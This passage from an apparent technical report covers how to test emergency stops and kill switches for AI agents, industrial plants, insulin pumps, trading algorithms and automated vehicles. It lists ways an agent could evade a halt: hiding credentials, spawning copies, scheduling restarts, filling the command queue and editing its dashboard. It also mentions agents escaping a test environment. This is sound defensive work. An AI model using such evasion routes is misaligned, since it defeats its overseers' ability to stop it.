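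An obstacle seldom prevents the whole test. For example, it may not be possible to interrupt a patient's insulin, but the assessor can still check that an unauthorized user's login does not trigger the stop. The provider should therefore say which of the seven claims it cannot demonstrate live, and which link in the stop path causes the difficulty.

### When the stop is itself hazardous

Suppose an AI system sets the feed rate of a chemical reactor, and its emergency halt closes the feed valve while cooling continues. Closing the valve at full production could upset the reaction, so the assessor tests the halt in stages. First, an operator presses the button with the valve locked open, and the assessor checks that the safety controller's command reaches the valve. Next, the controller moves the valve partway. Finally, the full halt is run at the next planned shutdown.

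These stages have to overlap. If the first ends with a reading on the controller's screen and the next begins with a technician applying a signal at the valve, nobody has tested the cable in between. Adding up the stage times also requires care. A valve that covers 15% of its travel in 1.2 seconds would close in 8 seconds at a constant speed, but the pressure across it rises as it closes and may slow it down. If the limit is 9 seconds, the assessor should wait for the full closure before recording a pass.

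Engineers call the partial movement a partial stroke test. A full test of a shutdown valve normally takes the process offline, as the trade magazine Process Industry Informer explains, whereas a partial stroke moves the valve's stem without closing the valve completely. The feed keeps flowing, and the staff learn whether a valve that has stood open for months can still move. A worked example from HSE, with figures chosen only for illustration, shows which faults this reveals:

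| Fault in the valve | Failures per year | Does a partial stroke reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The solenoid, which releases the valve, fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve does not close fully, or leaks when closed | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown faults | 0.006 | No |

The partial stroke test detects 56% of these failures. The rest build up undetected until the next full test, which in this example comes every four years. HSE therefore wants real demands on the valve to be considerably rarer than full tests. If the plant needed the valve every two years, the remaining faults would often show up in an emergency before a test could reveal them.

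Even a test that closes the valve completely is imperfect, because a valve can travel all the way and still leak. Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective* gives a typical effectiveness of about 70% for a test that confirms only full travel.

A planned shutdown is the best chance to see the whole sequence, but operators usually reduce production first, which makes the stop easier. The assessor can ask them to trigger the shutdown with the emergency button, at the highest load the plant's safety analysis allows for a deliberate stop. The extra cost is small because the plant was already due to shut down that day.

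Software agents also allow a partial test. If a hospital's purchasing agent runs forty helpers, the staff can halt one and revoke its access while the other thirty-nine keep ordering. This shows that the command arrives and that revocation works, but not that the login service can revoke forty sets of credentials at once, so the hospital still needs to test a full halt during a maintenance window.

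### When people depend on the service

A witnessed test should not interrupt a patient's insulin. It can be done on a bench instead, where the pump delivers into a container on a laboratory balance and a simulator supplies the blood readings. The simulator sends readings that lead the AI to propose dangerous doses, and the doctor triggers the halt. The assessor then checks that the AI's proposals stop and that the fixed dosing plan takes over. If the plan calls for one unit an hour, the pump should deliver eight units in eight hours. At the common strength of 100 units per millilitre, that is 0.08 ml, which the balance can measure.

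A bench test leaves out the patient, who might sleep through an alarm or be out of range of the network. A further test on a hospital ward, with a nurse and a second pump at the bedside, would cover some of this and would still be easier than an overnight test at home.

Running a backup during the test protects the people who depend on the service. Lu's rule, that a trusted replacement must take over before a needed service stops, applies to tests as well as real shutdowns. But a backup can hide a fault. If the nurse starts the second pump by hand before the halt, the test cannot show that the halt would have started the fixed plan on its own. The bench test can show this because it can run without a backup, since nobody is at risk if the plan fails to start.

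Some providers will claim that people depend on a service when an interruption would only be a nuisance. The hospital could probably halt its purchasing agent for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with two clerks ready to phone in urgent orders, at a cost of two hours' wages.

### When the dangerous condition is rare

Firms that trade by algorithm need to know how their software behaves in a market crash, but they cannot cause one for a test. In *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA, the UK's financial markets regulator, describes how ten such firms in Britain dealt with this. Some tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, some replayed data from past periods of market stress, and some did both. The FCA praised firms that quickly added each new crisis to their test data, but found that testing at some firms lacked sophistication or covered too few kinds of market.

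When a test replays a past crisis, the recorded prices do not react to what the algorithm does, whereas in a real crash a large firm that withdraws all its orders can make prices fall further. A replay can therefore show that the orders were cancelled, but not that the market would be in a reasonable condition afterwards.

Testers can also simulate the signal that a dangerous condition would produce, without creating the condition. To test a plant that halts when it detects chlorine, technicians can feed the controller the electrical signal that a detector would send, and check the detector separately with a small sample of test gas. The two tests must overlap at the cable, as with the valve.

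With an AI agent, the rare condition may be the agent's own misconduct. An assessor testing whether a halt works on an agent that hides spare credentials could wait a very long time for the model to hide any. The testers can instead replace the model with a short script that sends the program the kinds of request a misbehaving model might send. The script saves a spare key, starts a copy of the agent on another server, schedules a restart and ignores every request to stop. A stop path that bypasses the model should work the same way against the script as against the model, because in both cases it acts on the program's requests and permissions. Like the planted jobs, the script covers only the tricks that somebody thought of.

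### When events outrun any human

A trading algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second is too fast for a person with a stop button. The draft European standard that DIN published has a clause on this problem, and EU trading law already deals with it in detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets the rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It requires several layers of control:

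| Control | What it does | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders that exceed set prices, values, volumes or message counts | Automatic |
| Execution throttle | Disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | Automatic |
| Real-time alerts | Warn staff of unexpected trading within five seconds | Automatic, with a human response |
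| Kill functionality | Immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues | A decision by the firm |

The automatic layers matter most because they can stop the algorithm before a person could react. At 1,000 orders a second, an alert that takes five seconds comes after 5,000 orders, and a trader who needs ten more seconds to react lets through another 10,000. A throttle set to 50 executions stops the algorithm within a twentieth of a second, if each order counts as one execution. The throttle also meets the claims of hold and authority, since the system stays off until a particular person turns it back on.

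The kill functionality cancels only unexecuted orders. Completed trades stand, so the firm may be left holding a large position in a falling market. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have other arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions. These arrangements are the closest equivalent in trading to a safe state, and firms must review and test them every year.

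A firm with many trading systems does not have to connect them all to one red button. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, accepts a combination of switches and procedures that suits the firm's systems. But one decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. ESMA also mentions "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit disorder in the market. An assessor should ask how the firm reconciles these with immediate withdrawal, and should test both.

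RTS 6 requires firms to do most of this testing outside the live market. They must use a separate environment to check that an algorithm behaves as intended, works under stress and can be switched off when necessary. Once a year they must also stress-test their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, without affecting live trading. These stress tests use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume from the previous six months.

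Doubling the peak is a useful rule for any halt that shares a queue with ordinary traffic, but RTS 6 does not specify the period over which the firm should count messages. A firm could take its busiest day, double the total and spread the messages evenly over the hours. The busiest second of the real day might still contain more messages than any second of the test, so an assessor should ask for a test at twice the message rate of the busiest second.

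To test the throttle, the testers make an algorithm execute repeatedly in the separate environment. If the limit is 50, trading should continue at 49 executions and stop at 50, and the simulated venue should record no orders after that. An ordinary trader then tries to re-enable the system and should fail. Finally, the testers fill the order book at double the peak rate, someone gives the kill command, and the assessor compares the firm's list of cancelled orders with the venue's.

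This leaves the live connection to the market untested. The FCA found that firms introduced algorithms by placing small pilot trades in the real market under close scrutiny. A firm could test its kill functionality at the same stage on a few small orders, so that a failure would cost little. It should agree on the test with the venue beforehand, because placing orders only to cancel them can look like market manipulation.

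ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a 2024 review that followed a flash crash (a sudden, brief collapse in prices) in the Nordic markets in 2022. ESMA found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices often diverged and were not always robust. It now distinguishes between a soft block, which warns a trader, and a hard block, which the trader cannot override or avoid by splitting the order. A test of a hard block should therefore have a trader try both.

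The FCA judged that all ten firms in its review had adequate pre-trade controls, but it published no findings on whether their kill functions worked. The review is therefore better evidence about how firms test algorithms than about how well they can halt them.

### When parts of the system belong to others

A hospital that rents its model from a cloud provider cannot inspect the provider's servers, and it may have no right to switch off a supplier's ordering portal. It can still test the halt at the boundary it controls. The purchasing manager clicks "stop", and the assessor checks at the hospital's firewall that no more requests go out. The assessor then tries the old access keys on the outside services and watches for orders arriving from elsewhere.

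In the strictest version of this test, staff block the connection to the cloud provider before the manager clicks "stop". A halt that runs through the provider's own control panel will then fail. Similarly, ESMA expects trading firms' contracts to let them suspend or end algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent or intervention.

The boundary test has one large gap, because an agent or scheduled job on the provider's servers can keep running after the hospital cuts the connection, and it may still have valid credentials for a third company. To cover this gap, the hospital needs evidence from the supplier: a dated record of a halt test, the version and load tested, the name of the witness, and a list of everything that keeps running after a customer disconnects. A general assurance that the service is "fully interruptible" is not enough.

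Under RTS 6, a trading firm remains fully responsible for software it buys or outsources and must know enough about it to comply. ESMA accepts a contractual commitment from the supplier for technical requirements that the firm cannot meet itself, but the firm still answers to the regulator. However, the FCA found that firms using outside algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests and in some cases lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the algorithm.

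Each side of a boundary can also have its own stop. The European Commission's rules require a firm that lets clients trade on a venue through its access to be able to halt a client's flow of orders, using controls separate from the client's. A cloud provider could similarly offer one stop for the hospital and another for itself. The assessor would disable each in turn and test the other, because two stops that share a login system can fail together.

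### When the system changes too often

A full halt test takes days to prepare, and some AI systems change every week. The provider and the assessor can agree in advance which changes require a new test. ESMA lists six types of change after which trading firms should consider retesting. They carry over well to the purchasing agent, although the right-hand columns below are a suggestion and do not come from ESMA:

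| Type of change | Example for the purchasing agent | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | New standing instructions | Whether the agent starts new kinds of job, and whether they stop |
| Execution behaviour | Orders go out in parallel instead of one by one | The number of orders after the click, and the state of unfinished ones |
| Scope | A new department or supplier | The new credentials and connections |
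| Risk controls, including kill-switch logic | A new stop command | The whole halt |
| External dependencies | A new cloud host | The boundary, the old keys and automatic restarts |
| Retraining or changes to learned components | A new version of the model | The whole halt if it relies on the model; otherwise a search for leftover work |

Small changes are harder to deal with because, as ESMA warns, a series of them can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the purchasing agent's halt took 10.5 seconds at its last test, against a limit of 12. Ten updates each add 0.2 seconds, which no one considers important. The halt now takes 12.5 seconds, which exceeds the limit.

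A sensible rule would therefore require a new test after any listed change, after a fixed number of smaller ones, and at least once a year. This rule depends on honest records. RTS 6 requires trading firms to record what each material change was, when it took place, who made it and who approved it. The FCA found that some firms look for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. An assessor can do the same by picking a few "minor" updates at random and asking what each one changed.

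Changes on the other side of a boundary can also require a new test. A trading firm must repeat its connection tests when a venue materially changes its systems, even if the firm's own software has not changed. The hospital would need to know when a supplier rebuilds its portal, so the contract should require notice.

Automation makes frequent retesting much cheaper. The provider can build the planted jobs into a standard set of tests that runs on a copy of the agent before every release. The assessor checks the set, watches it run once, and later compares a few of its results with a halt on the live system. The set needs new jobs from time to time, or the provider's engineers will fix only the problems that the existing jobs reveal.

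### When the test can do harm outside its boundary

Perez recounts that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into an outside company's systems. A halt test carries some of the same risk, because the agent keeps running if the halt fails. The agent may also be more dangerous than usual if the testers have removed some of its safeguards to see whether the halt works without them.

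Lu proposes nesting one boundary inside another. Testers may relax safeguards within the inner boundary, but the controls at the outer boundary stay on. Neither the agents under test nor any agents helping with the test can alter these outer controls, which can be as simple as a network rule that blocks the public internet.

Before the test, the people in charge also agree on when to abandon it. Under Lu's conditions, they abandon it if the activity could affect real systems or people outside, if it exceeds the agreed limits, or if nobody can monitor it adequately any longer. For the purchasing agent, the limits might be 20 dummy orders and 15 minutes. If the agent is still working when it reaches either limit, a technician cuts the network connection by a route that the halt under test does not use, and the assessor records a failure.

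A closed boundary makes the test safer but less informative, because the agent loses the outside connections through which leftover work could go unnoticed. The assessor can split the test in two. The misbehaving script runs inside the closed environment, with no route to a real supplier. The ordinary agent then runs on the live system with a small spending limit, and the purchasing manager halts it there. Neither test would catch a fault that appears only when a misbehaving agent has real connections, and the assessor should note this in the record.

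Testers can also do harm by forgetting to clean up. A test order planted for 2 a.m. becomes a real order if somebody reconnects the agent to the real supplier at midnight. Lu recommends checking the configuration and any saved state the system will reuse before restarting it.

### Remote and recorded witnessing

Sometimes the system can stop safely but the assessor cannot easily be there, because the site is far away or too dangerous for visitors. *Remote Classification Surveys* (2022), from IACS, the association of the main ship classification societies, sets detailed rules for this situation. It applies to remote surveys that began on or after 1 January 2023, and allows a surveyor to work remotely only if this gives the same level of assurance as a visit. Eligible items include minor damage, minor equipment upgrades and certain parts of periodic surveys, but not the additional items specific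 to initial or renewal surveys.

Live video is the normal method under the IACS rules. The surveyor and crew must see the same picture in near real time and be able to talk to each other, and the surveyor normally controls the call and tells the crew what to film. The surveyor can accept recordings for some minor items, or where the signal fails, as it may in an engine room. Recordings must come with the date and time, the identity of the person who made them, and confirmation that they show the right ship. A surveyor who is not satisfied can refuse to approve the item or insist on a visit. The final report must say that the survey was remote and describe the means used.

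Governments are adopting similar limits for the surveys that international shipping law requires. *IMO III 11*, by DNV, another classification society, reports that an IMO sub-committee completed guidance on remote surveys in July 2025. The guidance calls for a risk assessment and for the ship's flag state to approve the plan, and it excludes the main safety certificates of passenger ships. ABS's *Brief* (2026) reports that the sub-committee agreed a year later to code every survey item as eligible, ineligible or conditionally eligible for remote work. A conditionally eligible item qualifies only if an approved specialist has physically examined it within the period for the survey. No item may be surveyed remotely two years in a row, and initial and renewal surveys are ineligible by default. The revised survey guidelines should take effect in January 2028.

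This pattern would suit halt mechanisms. The assessor attends the first test and any test after a major change, and may watch alternate routine repeats by video.

Accreditation bodies, which supervise certifiers, focus more on procedure. IAF (2025), a mandatory document from their international forum, has applied since 30 January 2026. It requires the assessor and the organisation to agree in advance to use remote technology. If they cannot agree, the assessor must use other methods. The assessor must also document the risks to the quality of the assessment, make sure those involved can use the equipment, and report how far the assessment relied on it and how well it worked. IAF accepts video as a way to see hazardous places. ISO/IEC (2024) gives more cautious guidance on remote audits of management systems, in which remote methods are not intended to replace on-site ones.

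IAF also recognises a "virtual site", where people work online regardless of where they are. A warehouse cannot be a virtual site because its work is physical, but the office that runs a purchasing agent could be one. An assessor who visits that office will mostly look at screens, which a remote assessor can do nearly as well. Direct access to the mail server's records is more useful to an assessor than being in the office.

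A camera filming the warehouse robot does not show what lies outside the frame, such as an engineer with a second stop control. It cannot convey the smell of a hot brake or the feel of a soapy floor. It also cannot prove that the button on screen is connected to the robot. An assessor on site could press the button on an unannounced lap and see whether the robot stops.

Delay on the video link can also distort the timing. If one camera films the button and another films the robot, and the robot's picture arrives 0.4 seconds later than the button's, a robot moving at 2 m/s appears to travel an extra 0.8 m. If the button's picture arrives later instead, a robot that stops too late can appear to pass. Filming the button and the robot in one frame removes most of this error, and recording on the camera itself avoids losing frames to a poor connection.

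Three safeguards make a remote test much stronger. The video feed should be live, and the assessor should direct the camera, including to places the provider did not plan to show. The assessor should also choose when the stop happens and announce it only seconds before. Finally, some of the data should come from a source the provider does not control, such as a sensor the assessor mailed to the site or a read-only account on the supplier's order system.

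Recordings alone are much weaker evidence because the provider can discard the failures. The assessor could send a random code that has to appear in the video, which proves the provider filmed it after the code arrived. But if each stop takes two minutes and the video is due within an hour, the provider has time for 30 attempts. A halt mechanism that fails nine times in ten would still produce at least one successful video 96% of the time. One continuous recording of a fixed number of stops prevents this, as long as the code arrives just before the start and the provider has to send the recording as soon as it ends.

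### Choosing the test

The choice can differ from claim to claim. For the insulin pump, the doctor's login may get a full live test, while the switch to the fixed dosing plan gets a bench test. The assessor starts at the top of this sequence for each claim and moves down only for a stated reason:

1. **Full live test.** Choose this if someone can halt the working system under the hardest credible conditions without putting anyone at unacceptable risk. An inconvenient date calls for a new date, and a distant site may call for a video link.
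2. **Reduced live test.** If the full test is unsafe, or its cost is out of proportion to the harm that a failed halt could do, change only what causes the problem. Lower the speed, halt one unit, move the valve partway, limit the agent's spending, run a backup, or wait for a planned shutdown.
3. **Off-service test.** If no live version is acceptable, use a bench or a separate environment. Keep as much of the real stop path as possible, including the actual button, controller and login system, and raise the load above its normal peak.
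4. **No test.** Choose this only if a test would destroy the part, if nobody can produce the condition or a fair imitation of it, or if every version is too dangerous. The claim then rests on other evidence. The record should give the reason, name the person who accepted it, and set a date to ask again, because new equipment or a planned shutdown may make a test possible.

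## Simulation, failure analysis and formal proof

An assessor can learn a good deal about a halt mechanism without stopping the live system. Engineers can simulate the stop, inject faults on a test bench, trace the stop path for weak points, or prove properties of its logic. Each method studies a stand-in, such as a model, a prototype or a diagram, so the evidence applies to the live system only to the extent that the stand-in matches it.

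### What the automated driving rules require

Driverless vehicles show how these methods can work together, because nobody can test every possible stop on a public road. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the vehicle's safe state, the "minimal risk condition", as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. To reach it, the vehicle slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 m.

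The vehicle must make this stop when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or when a fault leaves it unable to drive. Passengers must also be able to request the stop. The vehicle may move again only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. These rules address two of the seven claims, the safe state and hold.

The EU approval process has five parts: a set of traffic scenarios, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and a review of its safety concept, physical tests, a check on any simulator, and reporting once the vehicles are in service. Approval may draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but never on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests, such as staying in lane and avoiding a pedestrian. That set includes a lane change during a stopping manoeuvre, but no case in which a passenger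 asks the vehicle to stop. The authority can add such a case because it may test any of the performance requirements.

For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) comes much closer to a witnessed halt test. Testers override the moving vehicle from outside, then check how it leaves the minimal risk condition. In other tests they interrupt its wireless link, disconnect a sensor and disable one of its systems. The approval authority sets the pass criteria. These tests are easier to arrange than most because the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h.

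The United Nations rules put more weight on the manufacturer's own argument. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a global technical regulation and a corresponding UN Regulation on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft required an audited safety management system and a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also had to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests were credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, cites a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the drafts relied more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail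 tests.

This approach can cover situations that no fixed list of tests would include, but an audit mainly shows how a company manages safety. A manufacturer with excellent procedures could still sell a vehicle that stops in a bad place.

Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly a month after adoption, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. Terms differ too. An amendment proposed in May 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs refers to a "mitigated risk condition", so an assessor should check whether it sets the same requirements as the equivalent term in other documents.

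### When to trust a simulator

In the EU rules, verifying a simulator means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, for instance by comparing its answer with an exact solution. Validation is a separate check on whether the equations describe the real world, and it requires physical tests.

The manufacturer also has to find out which inputs matter most. For the warehouse robot, the floor matters more than the electronics. Weaker braking, at 1.0 m/s² instead of 1.5, adds 67 cm to the stopping distance, while an extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 20 cm. The physical tests should therefore concentrate on floors.

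Suppose the robot's maker tunes a simulator on one set of stops, then compares its predictions with four new ones. The maker and the assessor have agreed to accept errors of up to 5%, and the robot must stop within 2.2 m:

| Speed and floor | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s, dry | 0.63 m | 0.65 m | 3% |
| 1.5 m/s, dry | 1.20 m | 1.23 m | 3% |
| 2.0 m/s, dry | 1.93 m | 1.97 m | 2% |
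| 2.0 m/s, damp | 2.14 m | 2.33 m | 9% |

On the damp floor, the simulator predicts a successful stop but the robot overruns its limit, even though the simulator seems to pass with an average error of about 4%. The threshold should apply to each condition separately, and the comparison should include conditions close to the limit, where a small error can change whether the simulator predicts a successful stop.

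The rules call for safety margins that reflect the remaining uncertainty. If the simulator can underestimate damp-floor distances by 9%, a predicted distance should pass only if it is below 2.02 m. Lowering the robot's speed to 1.9 m/s would reduce the predicted distance to 1.96 m.

Stops used to tune a simulator cannot also be used to check it, because almost any simulator can be adjusted to fit a few known results. In a stricter arrangement, the assessor chooses several new conditions and the manufacturer submits its predictions before anyone runs the physical stops. Under the EU rules, the authority may run physical tests of the complete simulation tool but does not have to. The manufacturer must keep every simulator version that produced certification data and document the simulator's assumptions and limits in a "simulation handbook".

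A validated simulator can run thousands of stops, including combinations of load, floor and manoeuvre that a day of physical testing has to leave out. The results are good evidence for the time claim, and for the safe state if the simulation continues after the stop. They give little evidence about authority. They support the hold claim only if the simulation includes the slow processes that could undo the stop, such as a loss of brake pressure.

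If 10,000 simulated stops use the same wrong friction figure, they all contain the same error, so they do not justify the zero-failure bound for 10,000 independent trials. Recorded traffic, like a replayed market crash, does not respond to what the system does. If the simulated vehicle stops in its lane, the car behind carries on as it did in the recording. The EU rules call this open-loop testing. Engineers need a closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond, to find out whether a stopped vehicle causes a collision.

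### Real hardware in a simulated world

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the final hardware runs the final software, while a simulator supplies its inputs and receives its outputs. For the warehouse robot, the test bench might include the real stop button, safety controller and motor electronics, connected to simulated wheels on a simulated floor. An engineer could press the button ten thousand times without wearing out the brakes, covering every stage of docking and turning.

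The bench can reveal faults that a software-only simulation would miss, such as a slow processor, a loose connector or a command that arrives in the wrong format. It also provides a measured reaction time for use in the simulator. It gives no evidence about the actual brakes or tyres.

Fault injection extends the frozen-computer test to many kinds of deliberate failure. Testers might also cut a wire, corrupt a memory location or delay a message, then check whether the system detects the fault and still reaches its safe state.

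*An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes a prototype emergency stop built with Volvo Group for autonomous vehicles in enclosed areas such as ports and mines. The prototype has two channels, each of which reads the button and determines independently whether to stop. The channels run on different kinds of processor and exchange a status message every 5 milliseconds. If they disagree for 30 milliseconds, they treat this as a fault.

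Wen and Tan injected four faults into one channel and observed the other, then swapped the channels' roles and repeated the tests. For two of the faults, they physically disconnected an input. For the other two, they used software commands to make the channel report itself as unhealthy. In all eight tests, the other channel detected the fault and went into its error state.

The physical disconnections are the stronger evidence because the system had to detect a real loss of signal. The software commands set a fault flag directly, so they test how the channels react to a detected fault but not whether the diagnostics would have detected it. Wen and Tan tested the program memory check in a similar way, by altering the calculated checksum and leaving the memory intact. This triggered the error state, as it should.

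Even if the eight faults were also a random sample of everything that could go wrong, detecting all of them would rule out only miss rates above 31%, at 95% confidence. Wen and Tan's reliability calculation assumes that comparing the two channels detects 99% of dangerous faults in the inputs and outputs. Supporting that figure by sampling alone, at the same confidence, would require testing 299 randomly chosen faults and detecting every one.

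### Tracing the stop path

Failure analysis takes fewer resources because it needs only accurate drawings and people who know the system. Dynamically positioned ships undergo it before their trials. For each link in the stop path, the analysts ask whether the halt would still work if that link alone failed, and whether the AI component could disable the link. A link whose failure would prevent the halt is a single point of failure.

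For the hospital's purchasing agent, the analysis might begin like this:

| Link | What happens if it fails | How the agent could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that prompts the halt | Nobody knows to click "stop" | It writes the reports that the alert relies on |
| "Stop" button on the dashboard | The manager cannot send the command | It can edit the dashboard's settings |
| Login service | The manager cannot prove her authority | Its account can change other users' rights |
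| Message queue | The command waits or disappears | Its own traffic fills the queue |
| Record of running tasks | Leftover work continues | It decides which tasks to report |
| Credential service | Old keys keep working | It can create new keys |

Each entry in the last column points to a repair. If the agent can create keys, the hospital can remove that permission or have the halt revoke every key issued under the agent's account. If the agent's traffic can fill the queue, the stop command needs its own channel.

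A second stop helps less if it shares a dependency with the first. Suppose two stops each fail once in 100 demands for unrelated reasons. They would fail together once in 10,000 demands. If both also need a login service that is down for one demand in 200, the halt fails about 51 times in 10,000, and the login service causes nearly all of those failures.

The two channels of the Chalmers prototype share a push-button and run on a single chip, and Wen and Tan acknowledge that a power disturbance affecting both channels in the same way would go undetected. The prototype also lacks a final output stage that combines the two channels' decisions and acts on the vehicle. Its outputs are indicator lamps. This is reasonable for a prototype of the decision logic, but the part that would stop the vehicle remains to be built and tested.

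The design does better on independence from AI, because neither channel relies on the driving software. A manufacturer that ran the channels on the same chip as that software would still have to show that heavy computing by the software could not block or delay the stop.

### Checking the numbers behind a design

Wen and Tan aimed for Performance Level d, the second highest of the five levels in the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1. The level depends on the architecture, how long parts last before failing dangerously, how many faults the diagnostics detect, and how well the design resists events that disable both channels. The prototype met the target on every measure, but an assessor would want to examine three of the figures more closely.

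Wen and Tan define diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures detected. Using indicative values from the standard, they estimate it at 96% for one channel and 93% for the other. The weaker channel's figure is the plain average of 99% for inputs, 80% for logic and 99% for outputs, but under their definition a part that fails more often should count for more. If the logic caused over 47% of the dangerous failures, the channel's coverage would fall below 90%, the minimum for the target. The thesis also gives two different minimums for each diagnostic inside the logic, 60% in one chapter and 90% in another. The weaker channel's processor self-test, rated at 60%, would fail the higher one.

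The design scores 80 points for resisting shared failures, against a minimum of 65. Wen and Tan based 25 of those points on the protection against electromagnetic disturbance that a finished vehicle would have, and did not test the prototype for it. Without those points, the design scores 55 and fails.

The third figure is the average time to a dangerous failure, which Wen and Tan calculated as 1,863 years for one channel and almost 117,000 for the other. Both are far above the standard's 100-year cap. The calculations cover the chip's logic but leave out the push-button and the missing output stage, which could easily fail sooner.

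Wen and Tan disclose nearly all the information needed to make these criticisms, so their thesis is better evidence than a certificate that gives only the final level. An assessor should ask a provider to show the same working, and should mark each input as measured, calculated or assumed.

Failure analysis mainly supports the independence and completeness claims. It misses faults that nobody thinks of, and the drawings it relies on may be out of date. Testers can quickly check whether the drawings match the installation by pulling out one supposedly redundant cable or disabling one of two login servers.

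### What IEEE 7009 offers

An assessor judging a fail-safe design from its documents can compare it with IEEE 7009-2024. The engineering association IEEE (2024) describes the standard as a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It is intended for regulators and users as well as developers, and it is free, so a provider and an assessor can easily work from the same text.

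The working group also released its list of collected literature. Its chair, Wallace, writes in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* that the current version has 505 sources, including 365 systematic reviews or similar syntheses and 70 empirical studies. An assessor can search the list for research on a particular kind of failure. But Wallace warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard, so an assessor cannot use the list to tell which evidence supports which requirement.

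The standard does not replace tests of a particular system. Nor does it give a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

### Monitors that trigger the halt

Some halts start with software that watches the AI and stops it automatically. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, divides such monitors into three kinds according to what they watch:

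| Monitor | What it checks | Example for the insulin system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are of a kind the AI can handle | Blood readings arrive on time and within a plausible range | Unfamiliar inputs can look normal |
| Health | The AI's internal state, such as its confidence | The AI reports low confidence in a dose | The signal often comes from the AI itself |
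| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within safe bounds | The proposed dose is below a fixed hourly maximum | Tight bounds can remove much of the AI's benefit |

For a stop path, the health monitor is the weakest of the three. Adelard points out that the monitor is nearly always part of the AI component or dependent on its outputs, and warns against treating a confidence value as a probability. A wrong output with a high confidence value would not trigger the halt. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on software meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because it is usually trained on the same data as the AI and so has the same gaps.

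A behaviour monitor can be completely separate from the AI. A few lines of conventional code, or a mechanical limit on a valve, can enforce a maximum however the AI reached its answer. The assessor can test it with values just below, at and just above the limit. Choosing the limit is harder, because a dose below the hourly maximum can still be too high for a patient who has just exercised.

Each monitor also needs a recovery plan. Adelard expects most systems to move to a safe state or hand over to a person, because a conventional program probably can't do the AI's whole job. When the plan is a handover, the human readiness claim applies in full, because a monitor may detect a problem but alert a nurse who is too busy with another patient to stop the system.

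### Checking every state of the stop logic

Testing covers some of the sequences that a system could go through, while model checking covers all of them within a model of the system. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the moves allowed between them, and writes a rule that must never be broken. A program then explores every reachable state and, if one breaks the rule, reports the steps that led there.

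The logic in Wen and Tan's prototype is small enough to check by hand. It has four states, and each produces two signals:

| State | Meaning | Requests a stop? | Reports itself healthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INIT | Start-up checks | No | No |
| RUN | Normal operation | No | Yes |
| ESTOP | Someone pressed the button | Yes | Yes |
| ERROR | The channel found a fault | No | No |

One sensible rule is that the vehicle must stay stopped while the button is down. The missing output stage could break this rule if it stopped the vehicle whenever a channel requested it but ignored the health signal. Pressing the button moves a channel from RUN to ESTOP. A fault can then move it to ERROR, which withdraws the stop request. If the same happens in the other channel, the vehicle is free to move with the button still pressed. The rule holds if the output stage permits movement only when a channel requests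 no stop and reports itself healthy, because RUN is the only state that meets both conditions.

Another rule is that after an emergency stop, someone must release the button and then press reset. The direct transition out of ESTOP enforces this order, but a fault can let the channel bypass it. A fault moves the channel to ERROR. Once the fault has cleared, pressing reset moves the channel to INIT even if the button is still down. If someone releases the button during the 100 milliseconds that INIT lasts, the channel goes to RUN without a reset after the release.

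That sequence is unlikely and probably not very dangerous, and the program code may prevent it even though the published transition table does not. Still, it would be hard to find by pressing buttons. A simple remedy is requiring the button to be released before the channel can leave ERROR.

Each channel runs two copies of this logic, one for each contact, so the prototype has 256 combinations of states, not counting timers and messages. A computer can search that many almost instantly. Larger systems can have far more states than any computer can search, in which case engineers have to simplify the model.

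Model checking also suits software agents, whose failures often depend on the order of events. For example, a shutdown controller might work through a list of forty helpers, cancelling each in turn. If the last helper starts a new one just before it is cancelled, the new helper is not on the list and keeps running. A test might never reproduce that timing, but a model checker would find the fault if the model allows helpers to start new ones during shutdown. The fix is to block new tasks before cancelling existing ones.

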